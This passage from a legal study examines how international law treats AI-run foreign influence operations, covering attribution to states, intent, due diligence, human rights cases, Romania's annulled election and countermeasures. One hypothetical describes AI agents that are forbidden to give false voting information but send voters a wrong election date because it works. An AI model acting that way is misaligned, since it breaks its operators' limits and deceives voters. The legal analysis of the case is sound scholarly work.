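The false route sent to State B's civilians cannot be perfidy, but the law restricts it more than the order to the soldiers. In the worst case, the route leads into a minefield or towards shelling. State A could then reasonably expect the message to cause deaths, so the message would meet the Tallinn Manual's definition of an attack. An attack aimed at civilians is a war crime. The civilians' choice to walk there would be a weak defence, because State A chose the destination and hid the danger from them.

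State A might instead want the civilians to clog a road that State B's army needs, much as in CCDCOE's example of the bridge. Article 51 of the Protocol forbids the parties to use civilians' movements to favour or impede military operations. This rule fits the case closely and does not require anyone to be hurt. If State A has not ratified the Protocol, State B would have to rely on the customary ban on using human shields, which fits less well because the crowd is blocking an army rather than protecting one.

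Sending people along a route that is merely slow or leads nowhere useful is the most doubtful case. It threatens no violence, so the ban on terror would not apply unless the message also warned of a massacre. The duty of constant care would still apply, and State A would have difficulty explaining how deliberately giving a wrong route to people fleeing a war was consistent with it. Any use of the red cross or the international civil defence sign would break the separate rules on emblems.

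Constant care requires State A to take whatever steps are feasible. Because its system can identify the recipients and correct the message within minutes, State A would have a poor defence if it claimed that the route was safe when the message was sent and became dangerous only when the front moved. The same defence would be fair for a leaflet dropped from an aircraft, which nobody can take back.

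## Who is legally responsible for an automated operation

In the example so far, State A's own intelligence service has run the personas, so responsibility was not in dispute. Responsibility for real operations is seldom that clear. Anthropic could tie only four of its nine cases to a state, and nobody has publicly shown which Russian office, if any, ordered the Talarico video. International law holds a state responsible only for conduct that lawyers can treat as the state's own, a step they call attribution.

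The rules on state responsibility are in articles that the International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat the articles on attribution as customary international law, though the articles as a whole are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Failing to act can count as conduct. Whether damage or intention is also required depends on the rule at issue.

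### Whose conduct counts as the state's

A state is responsible for its organs, meaning its officials and government bodies, such as ministries, armies and intelligence agencies. It is also responsible for a unit that its own law does not recognise as an organ, if the unit depends completely on the state. The state can be responsible even if an official disobeyed orders. In the Caire case, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to a barracks and shot him. They had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them. But an official who uses an agency's computers purely to steal for himself acts as a private person.

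Article 5 covers people and organisations outside the government that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by European and Chinese lawyers, gives the example of a private firm that a government hires for national cyber defence. An influence firm will rarely qualify, because writing posts does not require governmental authority. A state is responsible for a company it owns, such as a news outlet, only if the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to achieve a particular result.

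Most disputes about influence operations fall under Article 8, which covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards, and the difference matters most when the private actor does something the state never mentioned.

| Link to the state | What it requires | If the private actor goes further |
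|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The state orders or requests the conduct, even without much detail | Attributable only if incidental to the mission |
| Direction | The state guides the actor over time without express orders | Probably the same, but courts have said little |
| Effective control | The state controls the specific operation and could stop it | Still attributable, even if the actor ignores some instructions |

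Finally, a state can take on responsibility afterwards if it acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. When militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue. The International Court held that this policy made the occupation an act of Iran. However, governments often praise things they did not do, and the International Law Commission wrote that verbal approval alone is not enough.

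### The effective control test

The control standard comes from the Nicaragua case. The International Court of Justice held that even "preponderant or decisive" American participation in financing, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their whole operation did not make the United States responsible for the contras' own acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras allegedly committed violations. The United States was still responsible for what its own officials did, including the support they gave the contras.

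If arming and guiding a rebel force for years does not give a state enough control to be responsible for the force's acts, paying a publicity firm plainly does not either. Chen and colleagues explain that the state must control the specific operation from beginning to end and keep the power to frustrate it. Their example is a state that secretly hires a software company to plant malicious code, oversees the work and ensures that the product reaches its targets. A client who sets a general goal and pays a monthly fee has much less control.

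State B would therefore do better to look for instructions. One message telling a firm to send out the wrong voting date would be enough, whoever managed the campaign day to day. But a careful client will not write that message, or will send it through an intermediary who has other clients. The coordinator of the Bangui radio operation drafted staff contracts demanding loyalty to Russia, but those contracts don't show who decided what went on air. *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* (Lipovský, 2024) describes the relationship between the Internet Research Agency and the Russian government as unclear, even after the US special counsel's investigation of the 2016 election.

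Patriotic volunteers are even further from meeting the test for state responsibility. According to Chen and colleagues, a state does not become responsible for hackers by sympathising with, encouraging, sheltering or funding them, giving them tools, or tolerating what they do. A government could therefore publish talking points and free software for making personas without being responsible for the people who use them.

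The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, overall control, in its 1999 Tadić judgment. A state met this test if it financed and equipped an armed group and also helped to plan and supervise its operations. Some scholars think the test would suit cyber operations better, because states deliberately keep their involvement below effective control. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to call this test law. Even if it were, it would not cover many volunteers, because the tribunal designed it for organised armed groups.

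The high threshold is justified because a state should answer for its own conduct and not for everyone who shares its aims, but it rewards governments that outsource. A state is plainly responsible for a campaign its officers run, but if they pay a company to run the same campaign with little oversight, the law may not attribute it to any state.

### Finding the operator and proving the link

Investigators use "attribution" in a different sense from lawyers. Technical attribution means tracing an operation to particular machines, accounts and people. Governments also make political attributions, public accusations that often rest on intelligence. Neither establishes who is legally responsible. Even if Storm-1516 made the Talarico video, for example, a lawyer would still need to know who instructed or controlled the group.

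AI has weakened several clues investigators use to identify operators. Mistakes in English used to hint at a propagandist's native language, but a language model writes fluently for everyone. Posting times once suggested an office's time zone, but software can post at any hour or imitate a person's sleep schedule. Rented accounts may serve several customers in turn, so two campaigns that use the same accounts may have only a supplier in common. Shared phrasing is also weak evidence of a common operator if millions of people use the model that wrote it.

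AI can also create better evidence than investigators had before. People who use a company's model leave prompts, files and payment details with that company, and a prompt may contain the instruction that Article 8 requires. Anthropic could describe the Emirati operator's instructions to its model because it had the records. State B would need the company's cooperation or a court order to obtain such records, and they may not exist if State A runs a downloadable model on its own machines.

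### What standard of proof applies

No treaty fixes the standard of proof for attributing an influence operation. The state that brings a claim normally has to prove it. Some writers would instead require the state whose infrastructure was used to prove its innocence, since it has better access to the facts, but Chen and colleagues did not find such a rule in existing law. Such a rule would also be easy to abuse, because a country could run an operation from a rented server in another state to shift the blame to that state.

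International courts vary the standard of proof with the charge. They may ask which account the evidence favours, or require clear and convincing proof. For exceptionally grave accusations such as genocide, the International Court of Justice has required evidence that is "fully conclusive". Election interference would probably fall in between. When Nicaragua submitted a second manual, an illustrated guide to sabotage, and blamed the CIA, the Court did not treat it as an American act because the evidence of the CIA's authorship was newspaper reports.

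Most governments respond to influence operations without going to court. The European and Chinese members of Chen's group disagree about how certain a government must be, in such cases, about which state is responsible. The Europeans hold that international law sets no particular standard, but that a government that retaliates against the wrong state may itself break the law. The Chinese members want a minimum threshold, though they accept that it may be hard to define. The Czech government has written of "a sufficient degree of certainty", which is sensible but vague.

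None of the governments that have published positions accepts a legal duty to disclose its evidence. This protects sources, but it leaves other governments to judge an accusation by how much they trust the accuser. If State B hacks State A's service and finds the campaign files, the European members would let it rely on them but still hold it responsible for the hack. The Chinese members would, in principle, reject the files as a basis for a public accusation. The International Court took something like the European approach in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, when it condemned Britain's unlawful collection of evidence in Albanian waters but used the evidence.

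### Whether the state must mean to coerce

Even if everyone agrees that State A launched an AI agent, State A may argue that it never intended what the agent did. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, treats intent as a separate question from attribution. When a military unit uses an autonomous tool, the operation is attributable to the state whether or not the unit could have foreseen the consequences. Software is not an independent actor in law, because people built it and decided to use it.

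Schmitt argues that how much foreseeability and intention matter in deciding whether a state broke a rule varies from rule to rule. A state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to, as when software its spy agency sent to map a foreign network unexpectedly damages the network. In Schmitt's view, a breach of non-intervention does require intention, because the state must be seeking to deprive another of a choice. He considers a state that steals vaccine research, causing the laboratories to shut down to check their data. On his reasoning, this would not be intervention, because the state did not want to slow the work.

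This gives officers an awkward incentive to set an agent a broad goal and never read its output, because they can then honestly say they did not intend its false claims. One answer is to infer intention from what they did know. An officer who tells a system to reduce turnout among a party's supporters intends to keep people from voting, even if the system generated the false voting date. That intention is much harder to infer if the goal was to make a candidate less popular.

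International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points towards objective tests, such as whether the harm was a sufficiently direct and foreseeable result of the state's conduct. That approach suits the ban on force, which concerns effects, but applying it to intervention would remove an element that Schmitt and several governments regard as part of the rule. Lawyers could still use foreseeability as evidence. If an agent had invented voting information in testing, officers who deployed it unchanged would struggle to argue that they did not expect it to give a false voting date.

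### Mines, a manual and a disobedient officer

States have long used devices that act without further human control. When a sea mine sinks a ship, nobody would excuse the state that laid it on the grounds that no sailor chose the target. The comparison works for attributing an automated operation to a state, but less well for establishing intention, because a mine does only what its makers designed it to do, while a language model can produce a lie that nobody had thought of.

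The CIA's manual on psychological operations is a closer comparison, since it also went out with little supervision. A low-level contract employee wrote it, according to press reports that the International Court of Justice cited. A US congressional committee found that hardly anyone else at the agency had paid attention to it, that its original purpose was to moderate the contras' behaviour, and that the cause was negligence, not an intention to break the law. The Court still held the United States responsible for encouraging violations. A state can therefore be in breach because of a text that few of its officials paid attention to, at least under a rule that depends on what the state knew or must have known.

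One might instead compare the agent to a disobedient officer. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* notes that most debate in this area has been about autonomous weapons. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) proposes that weapons able to change their own rules of operation be treated like state organs, making the state that deploys them responsible for whatever they do.

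Treating software as a state organ would be simple, but it is probably unnecessary for State A, whose officers are already organs. It also fits badly with the Commission's commentary, which requires an act of the state to involve a human being or group. It would not solve the problem of intention either, because calling software an organ does not give it a purpose that a court could examine. The manual is the better guide because it focuses on what the people in charge knew and failed to check.

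### What states must do about operations on their territory

A state that did not run an operation may still be responsible for letting it continue. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned shipping. Lawyers derive from this ruling a duty of due diligence, which obliges states not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate another state's rights.

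It is uncertain how far this duty binds states online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included a version of it among voluntary norms. The European members of Chen's group, however, regard it as an obligation to at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that comes from or passes through a state's infrastructure. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 also treats the duty as binding, but only for operations with serious adverse consequences.

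The reasoning in Corfu Channel does not exclude information, but the duty of due diligence protects only rights that the target state already has. A sensible test is whether the operation would be unlawful if a state ran it. Without such a limit, an authoritarian government could demand that its neighbours silence exiles. Under this test, the host state's duty depends on the disputed meaning of coercion. The host state would have to act against a firm that was sending false voting dates to a large part of the electorate. On the strict reading of coercion, it would not have to act against a firm sending fabricated videos of a candidate, and on either reading it could mostly ignore opinion posts.

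The steps a state must take also depend on what it knows and can do. If State B gave Turkey good evidence that an Istanbul company was about to send the false date, Turkey should investigate and use its powers to stop it. The home state of a social media platform could pass on the warning and ask the company to preserve records. It could not excuse itself just by saying that its own law prevented it from doing more, because under Article 3 of the Commission's articles national law does not decide whether a state has breached an international duty. Human rights law would, however, limit what it could order removed. The home state of an AI developer could ask the company to find and close the operators' accounts. That would achieve nothing if the operators had downloaded the model, but the state would not breach a duty to take reasonable steps by failing to do something impossible.

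None of this obliges a state to monitor everything people write on its territory. Merely suspecting that some customers of an AI company are propagandists would not put a state in breach either, or every country with such a company would always be in breach.

### Foreign algorithms with no state behind them

Toma (2025), in *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, argues that the law should go further and recognise influence that no government directs. His main example is Kenya's 2022 general election. Before the vote, Mozilla researchers found more than 130 TikTok videos containing ethnic hate speech and other inflammatory content. The videos had over 4 million views, and TikTok's recommendation system had helped spread them. The researchers found no foreign directive. Engineers abroad had built the system to hold people's attention, and it was operating normally.

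Toma argues that when a result resembles foreign interference, the law should not disregard it just because nobody intended to interfere. He proposes a legal category for the measurable effects of foreign-run algorithms on a country's political debate, culture or languages. Effects in this category would trigger disclosure and oversight, with the burden on the companies. He compares this with environmental law, which often makes polluters liable without proof of intent or negligence.

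The argument fails at attribution as a claim about existing international law, because a company's ranking system is private conduct. Toma himself also accepts that its influence may not meet the classic definition of coercion. The argument is stronger as a proposal for new law, since a platform can affect far more people than most covert networks reach. The pollution analogy is weak, however, because chemists can compare a river with clean water, but there is no neutral ranking of posts against which to measure distortion. The figure of 4 million views also does not measure how many Kenyans changed their minds.

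The category would also be broad enough to cover foreign search engines and translation tools. To avoid policing speech, Toma places his duties on platforms, but a government could still use "informational sovereignty" to punish a platform for carrying the government's critics. Ordinary regulation seems a better fit. Kenya cannot regulate an operator it has not found, but it knows who runs TikTok and can make rules for services offered to its people, as the EU has done.

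A state becomes internationally responsible if its government uses a platform's algorithm in this way. If State A told a platform to bury a party's posts in State B, the platform would be acting on State A's instructions, and its conduct would be attributable to State A. The same would be true if State A owned the company and used its shares to get that result. The feed might look the same to an outside observer whether or not State A was involved, so State B would need evidence from inside the company.

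### Four senders of the false voting date

In the second stage of the hypothetical operation, 200,000 voters in State B receive a false election date. The versions below differ in who or what decided to send it.

If a military cyber unit of State A ran the operation, State B has to prove only that the unit sent the messages. Even if the commander had forbidden anything about voting procedures and a captain sent the date anyway, State A is responsible, as Mexico was for its officers. State A might argue that the captain's wish to keep people from voting was not the government's. The better answer is that his intention counts, because the Commission's commentary refers to the intention of the "relevant State organs or agents", and he was the relevant one here.

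State A's information ministry hires an agency in a third country to damage a candidate. If the brief asks for the false date, the agency is acting on instructions. If it asks only for hostile publicity and the agency adds the date, State B's case is much weaker. A state that gives outsiders lawful instructions is generally not responsible if they carry them out unlawfully, and hostile publicity is lawful on the strict reading. State B could argue that misleading the candidate's supporters was incidental to damaging the candidate. Evidence that ministry officials approved the recipients and could halt the mailing would help it more, because if State A had effective control, it would still be responsible even if the agency ignored an instruction. The ministry's payments are State A's own conduct in either case, but paying for publicity is very different from funding the contras.

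A citizen of State A who admires its president runs 500 personas from home, unpaid, with a downloaded model. She takes her themes from state television, and the president later calls her a patriot. Her messages are not attributable to State A, because encouragement and praise are neither instructions nor adoption. This would change if the president announced that State A had acted through her. Some lawyers would also find adoption if State A's hackers shielded her network from attempts to shut it down. Otherwise State B must rely on due diligence and show that State A knew what she was sending and could have stopped her.

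State A's intelligence service tells its AI agents to make a candidate in State B less popular and forbids false statements about how to vote. The agents try thousands of messages, find that the candidate's supporters respond to reminders about polling day, and start sending some of them the wrong date. The messages are attributable to State A because its officers launched and ran the agents. On the view that sovereignty is a binding rule, State A has breached State B's sovereignty if the messages interfere with the election commission's work, whatever the officers intended.

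A breach of the non-intervention rule is harder to establish against State A here. If the officers took the ban on false voting information seriously, it is good evidence that they did not intend to keep anyone from voting. A court would want to know whether they tested the system, whether they would be alerted if it broke the ban, and how soon they checked the logs. If they found the false dates on the first evening and sent corrections, State A probably did not intervene. If they read the logs, saw that the messages were working and left the system running until the polls closed, State B could treat every message sent after they read the logs as deliberate.

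## Human rights duties and lawful responses

State A's false voting date harms voters directly, but the rules on intervention and sovereignty protect states, so governments normally invoke them. Human rights treaties protect individuals, but in practice they do little to restrain State A. They matter more for what State B owes its voters and how far it can go to protect them.

### Whether State A owes duties to voters abroad

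The ICCPR protects freedom of thought, the right to hold opinions without interference and the right to vote. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". If State A had sent the false date and the fabricated video to its own citizens, there would clearly be grounds to claim that it had violated these rights.

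State A's duties under the covenant may not extend to the recipients, because they live in State B. Article 2 obliges each party to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The Committee interprets this to include anyone abroad who is within a state's power or effective control. The United States holds that a person must meet both conditions, which excludes people outside its borders. Even the Committee's reading best fits people such as prisoners whom a state's soldiers hold abroad. State A has no comparable power over someone reading a message on a phone in State B.

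One way around this is to look at where the state acts. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights allowed two people living outside Britain to complain about British interception of their communications, because the interception happened in Britain. State A's officers also work on their own territory. But an agency invades someone's privacy when it copies and searches their emails, whereas State A does not interfere with anyone's opinion until a person abroad reads the message.

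Another argument relies on foreseeable effects. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee wrote that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad whose lives its activities affect directly and foreseeably. The false date would meet a similar test for the right to vote, since State A chose the recipients and expected them to miss the election. The video would meet it less easily, because nobody can tell whose vote it changed. However, the Committee wrote only about the right to life. Governments have a reason to resist extending the test to speech, since any state with a foreign broadcasting service might then owe human rights duties to its listeners everywhere.

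Self-determination avoids the problem of jurisdiction, because Article 1 of the covenant protects peoples, while the limit in Article 2 concerns individuals. But there is no agreed threshold for a violation. Voters would also struggle to find a court, and most can realistically sue only their own government. The European Convention on Human Rights ceased to bind Russia in September 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it, and China and Iran were never parties.

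### Bradshaw and the duty to protect voters

Three British members of Parliament, Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, sued their government. They relied on two parliamentary reports about Russian attempts to influence British politics, including the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. The prime minister had refused to order an independent investigation, and the British courts would not hear their challenge. They complained that Britain had neither investigated the allegations nor created adequate legal protection. For example, online political adverts did not have to show who paid for them, and agents of foreign governments did not have to register.

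Article 3 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights requires elections that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people" in choosing the legislature. Before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), most violations of this article concerned a government's own conduct, such as barring candidates or breaking its own electoral law. *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR* describes *Bradshaw* as the first case in which the judges recognised that foreign disinformation engages the right to free elections.

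Under the judgment, a state may have to take protective measures, and keep them under review, if interference by a hostile state creates a real risk of impairing the "very essence" of voters' rights. The judges held that a flagrant failure to investigate credible allegations could itself raise an issue if it left the state unable to protect its voters, though they did not create a separate duty to investigate.

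The judges held that a state should act once it has evidence of a threat to its democracy, and that it may act before the threat is established and imminent. A summary by the Court's staff, which does not bind the judges, is narrower and refers to evidence of a "sufficiently established and imminent threat to democracy".

The judges left states a wide margin of appreciation, meaning broad freedom to choose their own measures. They found international agreement that election interference is a serious danger, but no clear consensus on what governments should do about it. They also thought it hard to measure how influence campaigns affect voters, and warned that hasty laws could become censorship.

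The judges ruled unanimously for Britain on this basis. They accepted that its initial response had shortcomings, partly because the government appeared not to have looked for evidence of successful interference. But two parliamentary committees had investigated, and Parliament had then passed three acts, which require online campaign material to identify its promoter, make foreign interference a crime and regulate internet companies. The applicants called this "too little, too late". The judges found that the measures appeared to address the applicants' complaints, and that any remaining failings were not grave enough to destroy the essence of the right.

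The ruling became final in December 2025, after the Court declined to refer it to its Grand Chamber. De Naeyer (2026) concludes in *The Bradshaw Show* that states must act, but that the Court has largely left undefined what they must do. This criticism is fair, since a government might satisfy the test by holding one inquiry and passing a weak law. But a more exact duty would have been hard to justify, because the judges had little evidence of which measures work.

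The duty also covers only elections to a legislature, so State B's voters could not rely on it in a presidential election.

### Limits on punishing false statements

Any measure State B takes must also respect Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression. A Ukrainian case from before social media shows how Article 10 limits punishment for passing on a fabrication.

During Ukraine's 1999 presidential campaign, Salov, a lawyer for a rival candidate, circulated a forged issue of the newspaper *Holos Ukrayiny*. According to the forgery, President Leonid Kuchma had died of an alcohol-related heart condition and a lookalike had taken his place. A court convicted Salov of interfering with voters' rights and gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence and a fine. He also lost his licence to practise law.

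In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the story was a false statement of fact but ruled that the conviction violated Article 10. Salov had not produced the forgery, had only eight copies and said that he doubted the story. The Ukrainian courts had not shown that he meant to deceive anyone. The Court added that Article 10 does not prohibit people from passing on information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue. One judge found a violation only because the penalty was so severe.

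The forged newspaper in Salov's case closely resembles State A's fabricated video. A citizen of State B who shares the video is in Salov's position, but the officers who made it are not. The Council of Europe study argues that foreign manipulation operations are not a legitimate exercise of human rights. That is true of the officers' conduct, but many of the people who spread a successful fake believe it is real.

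*Kita v. Poland* (2008) concerned a faster and milder procedure, which let Polish judges rule within 24 hours on untrue campaign material. Six days before local elections in 1998, Kita, a teacher, distributed leaflets accusing named officials of mismanaging school funds. The courts ordered Kita to apologise in a newspaper and, after an appeal, to pay about €85 to a hospital. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation despite the small sum, because the Polish courts had treated the whole leaflet as false fact without quoting any of it or asking which statements were opinions. They had also issued their valid rulings only after the election, when speed no longer served any purpose.

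These cases do not protect every election lie. In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights recognised that it is important to protect elections from false information that influences the result. A rapid order against the false voting date would be much easier to defend than one against the video, because the correct date is on the public record and nobody needs to judge a candidate's character. Removing the 10,000 personas is easier still to defend, since no real citizen loses an account.

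State B might want to use AI to find the personas. Lahmann, Custers and Scott (2025), in *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, warn that such a system needs data about ordinary users to distinguish them from adversaries, and that its mistakes could lead to wrong accusations. They consider the research on the harm from influence campaigns inconclusive, so a government would have to justify the system as a precaution, base it in law and keep it strictly proportionate. Labels carry a similar risk. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against Russia's "foreign agent" labels, which fostered suspicion of independent groups and journalists.

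### Romania's annulled election

Romania took a much more drastic step on 6 December 2024, when the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the entire presidential election two days before the runoff. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist and pro-Russian independent, had come first in the opening round on 24 November. The court had ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December, and on 4 December the president had declassified intelligence notes about the campaign.

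*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) reports that the judges found one candidate had benefited from opaque use of AI and other digital technologies, preferential treatment on social media and campaign material without the labels that electoral law required. The candidate had declared a campaign budget of zero, which contradicted the intelligence notes. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" and pointed out that the same judges had declined to annul the first round four days earlier.

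The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set out general standards in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) but declined to judge the Romanian ruling. In its view, courts should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances, when irregularities may have affected the result. They need not prove that the result changed, which would be too demanding, but they must identify the violations and the evidence. Classified intelligence may provide context but must not be the only basis for annulment.

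The Commission doubted that the content of candidates' campaign messages could justify annulment, but accepted that serious breaches of finance and transparency rules could. The Romanian judges relied largely on those rules, so their decision was weaker in its evidence than in its legal grounds. The public could read the declassified notes, but outsiders could not easily check an intelligence service's conclusions. Romania Insider judged in *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* that the ruling breached most of the Commission's principles, but the Commission itself made no such finding.

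Călin Georgescu challenged the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election at the European Court of Human Rights. The court rejected his application without assessing the evidence for the annulment, because the right to free elections in Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights does not cover presidential elections.

Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan, but the argument over the annulled 2024 election has continued. On the second anniversary of the annulment, Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted that no report had appeared and quoted an analyst who described a "collective trauma". Augustin Zegrean, a former president of the Constitutional Court, called the annulment a black stain on the Court's history in an interview with Novacovici and Hera (2026), *INTERVIU Fost președinte CCR*. The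 Court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, argues that the ruling drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*).

The ruling also does little to support a legal claim against Russia. President Dan said in November 2026 that Russian influence was not the legal ground for the annulment, as Nitu (2026) reported in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*. The Venice Commission had noted that the decision did not explicitly mention foreign influence, although the judges referred to Romania's sovereignty and relied partly on its foreign intelligence service. To hold another state responsible, a government needs findings about who ran the operation, which a ruling on campaign finance does not provide.

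Norway has a narrower rule. Since 2022 its constitution has allowed two-thirds of parliament to order a new election if something extraordinary has prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting. The Venice Commission gives cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns as possible causes. State A's false date could trigger this rule if it kept enough people at home, but the fabricated video could not. Parliament would therefore not have to decide how many voters a lie had persuaded, although leaving the decision to politicians who might gain from a second vote would be risky.

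### Responses that need no prior breach

State B has several options against State A even if State A broke no international law. The mildest is exposure, which means publishing the accounts, the evidence and a correction. Corrections worked in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, but they have to arrive in time. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, an audio deepfake circulated in which the politician Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a journalist. Lahmann and colleagues note that this happened during the pre-election silence that the law imposes on the media.

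State B can also close the accounts with the platforms' help and prosecute anyone within its reach. It can respond to State A itself with retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a government expel a diplomat without giving a reason. A government may also normally refuse visas, end aid and stop buying another country's goods. In 2023 the EU froze the assets of Struktura and the Social Design Agency, the two companies that researchers had linked to Operation Doppelgänger, without first having to show that their work amounted to intervention.

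Some sanctions conflict with a legal duty. State B might have promised State A market access in a trade agreement, for example, and state immunity protects much of a foreign state's property abroad. State B then needs a treaty exception or another legal justification. Domestic and human rights law also protect the individuals it sanctions.

### When State B may take countermeasures

Unlike retorsion, a countermeasure is lawful only as a response to a breach. In an influence case, the most likely countermeasure is a cyber operation against the sender's servers. According to press reports, US Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the 2016 accounts, on the day of the 2018 US midterm elections. State B could do the same to the operators of State A's personas.

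The International Law Commission's 2001 articles limit the countermeasures a state may take against another state that has breached an obligation owed to it. The injured state must aim to make the other state stop or repair the harm, not to punish it. Countermeasures must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible and free of any threat or use of force. The injured state must normally ask the other state to comply and offer to negotiate first, though it may act at once if it urgently needs to protect its rights. It must lift the countermeasures once the other state has complied.

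The most demanding condition for countermeasures is that a breach must have occurred. A government that takes them does so at its own risk, because an honest mistake about the law or the culprit does not make them lawful. If the personas run on a rented server in a third country, shutting it down may also violate that country's rights. State B would need that country's consent or a separate legal claim against it.

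Britain doubted the sovereignty rule in 2018. On that view, briefly disabling a foreign server might be lawful, in which case State B would not need to justify it as a countermeasure. A government that rejects the rule therefore has fewer grounds to complain about foreign cyber operations but more freedom to respond with its own.

State B's allies can expose the operation and impose sanctions, but governments disagree about whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured one. Estonia argued in 2019 that such countermeasures are lawful, while France rejected the idea the same year.

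If State B cannot identify the sender, it might plead necessity, which does not require proof that another state broke the law. Necessity excuses an otherwise unlawful act only in exceptional cases, when the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A government would struggle to show that shutting down a foreign server was the only way to deal with false posts when it could correct them or ask platforms to remove them.

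### How the meaning of coercion limits State B's choices

State B can respond with exposure, expulsions and most sanctions throughout the first three stages. It can take countermeasures only if State A has broken international law, which for most of State A's conduct depends on how coercion is defined.

| State A's conduct | Countermeasures on the strict reading | Countermeasures on the wider reading |
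|---|---|---|
| Eighteen months of divisive posts | No | Probably not, without evidence of serious harm |
| Fabricated video | No | Arguable |
| False voting date | Only if it keeps enough people from voting | Yes, on a somewhat lower threshold |
| Call to support an invasion | Possible under the ICCPR's ban on war propaganda | The same |

Suppose State A sends only the video, and State B's cyber unit can disable the system for the rest of election week. On the wider reading, a severe deception of voters may be intervention, and a short shutdown would be a proportionate reply. On the strict reading, State A has not broken the rule against intervention. If State B disables the system anyway, it may violate State A's sovereignty, and State A could claim a right to countermeasures.

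The false date gives State B a stronger case than the video does. If it kept enough people from voting, even someone who reads the law strictly could accept countermeasures. If not, State B could still claim a breach of its sovereignty, although a smaller breach justifies a smaller response. Because the same system sends both messages, lawfully shutting it down over the false date would also stop the video. State B's lawyers should base their case on the date, even if ministers were angrier about the video.

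If State B discovers the false date only after the polls close, a shutdown would come too late to protect anyone's vote. Countermeasures could still pressure State A to make reparation, perhaps by paying for a new election. State B would have to decide separately whether to hold one, and its turnout records would give it firmer evidence than the Romanian judges had.

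## Should new international rules close the gaps?

Under existing law, State B has a good claim over the false voting date, a doubtful one over the fabricated video and almost none over eighteen months of posts by fake citizens. Governments have twice tried to write peacetime rules about hostile information from abroad, first for radio and later for the internet. Neither attempt helps State B much, and both made Western governments wary of trying again.

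### Radio propaganda and the 1936 convention

In September 1936, a conference of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, adopted the International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace. Each party promised to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited war or incited people in another party's territory to act against that territory's internal order or security. Each also promised to stop and correct false statements likely to harm "good international understanding" if the broadcasters knew or should have known they were false.

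The rule on non-intervention is much narrower than the 1936 broadcasting convention, under which a government could complain about a false statement from abroad without proving coercion or even an intention to deceive.

The convention came into force in 1938, but Germany, Italy and Japan never joined, so it did not bind the governments whose propaganda caused the most alarm. The Soviet Union and several allies joined during the Cold War, with reservations that left them wide freedom to act against foreign broadcasts. Western governments feared that Moscow would use the treaty to justify jamming their radio stations. The Netherlands, France, Britain and Australia withdrew between 1982 and 1985.

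The convention is still in force and Russia is a party, but it fits modern operations badly because it concerns transmissions from broadcasting stations. It would not even cover the Russian-run radio project in Bangui, because that station broadcast from inside the country it was trying to influence.

### The information security code

In September 2011, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft International Code of Conduct for Information Security. States that signed up would have made voluntary pledges, including to cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment". In 2015 the four states, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, proposed a revised draft without the reference to the spiritual and cultural environment. Under it, states would pledge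 not to use digital networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability.

As written, the 2015 pledge would cover most of what State A does, and much of what Russia did in 2016. Western governments opposed it, and the General Assembly never adopted either draft. Those governments use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting networks and data, whereas the sponsors' "information security" also covers what people read. A government could have cited the code against an exile's newspaper or a foreign broadcaster. Western governments also thought that existing international law already applied online, and that the sponsors wanted to give states control of an internet that companies, engineers and civil groups help run.

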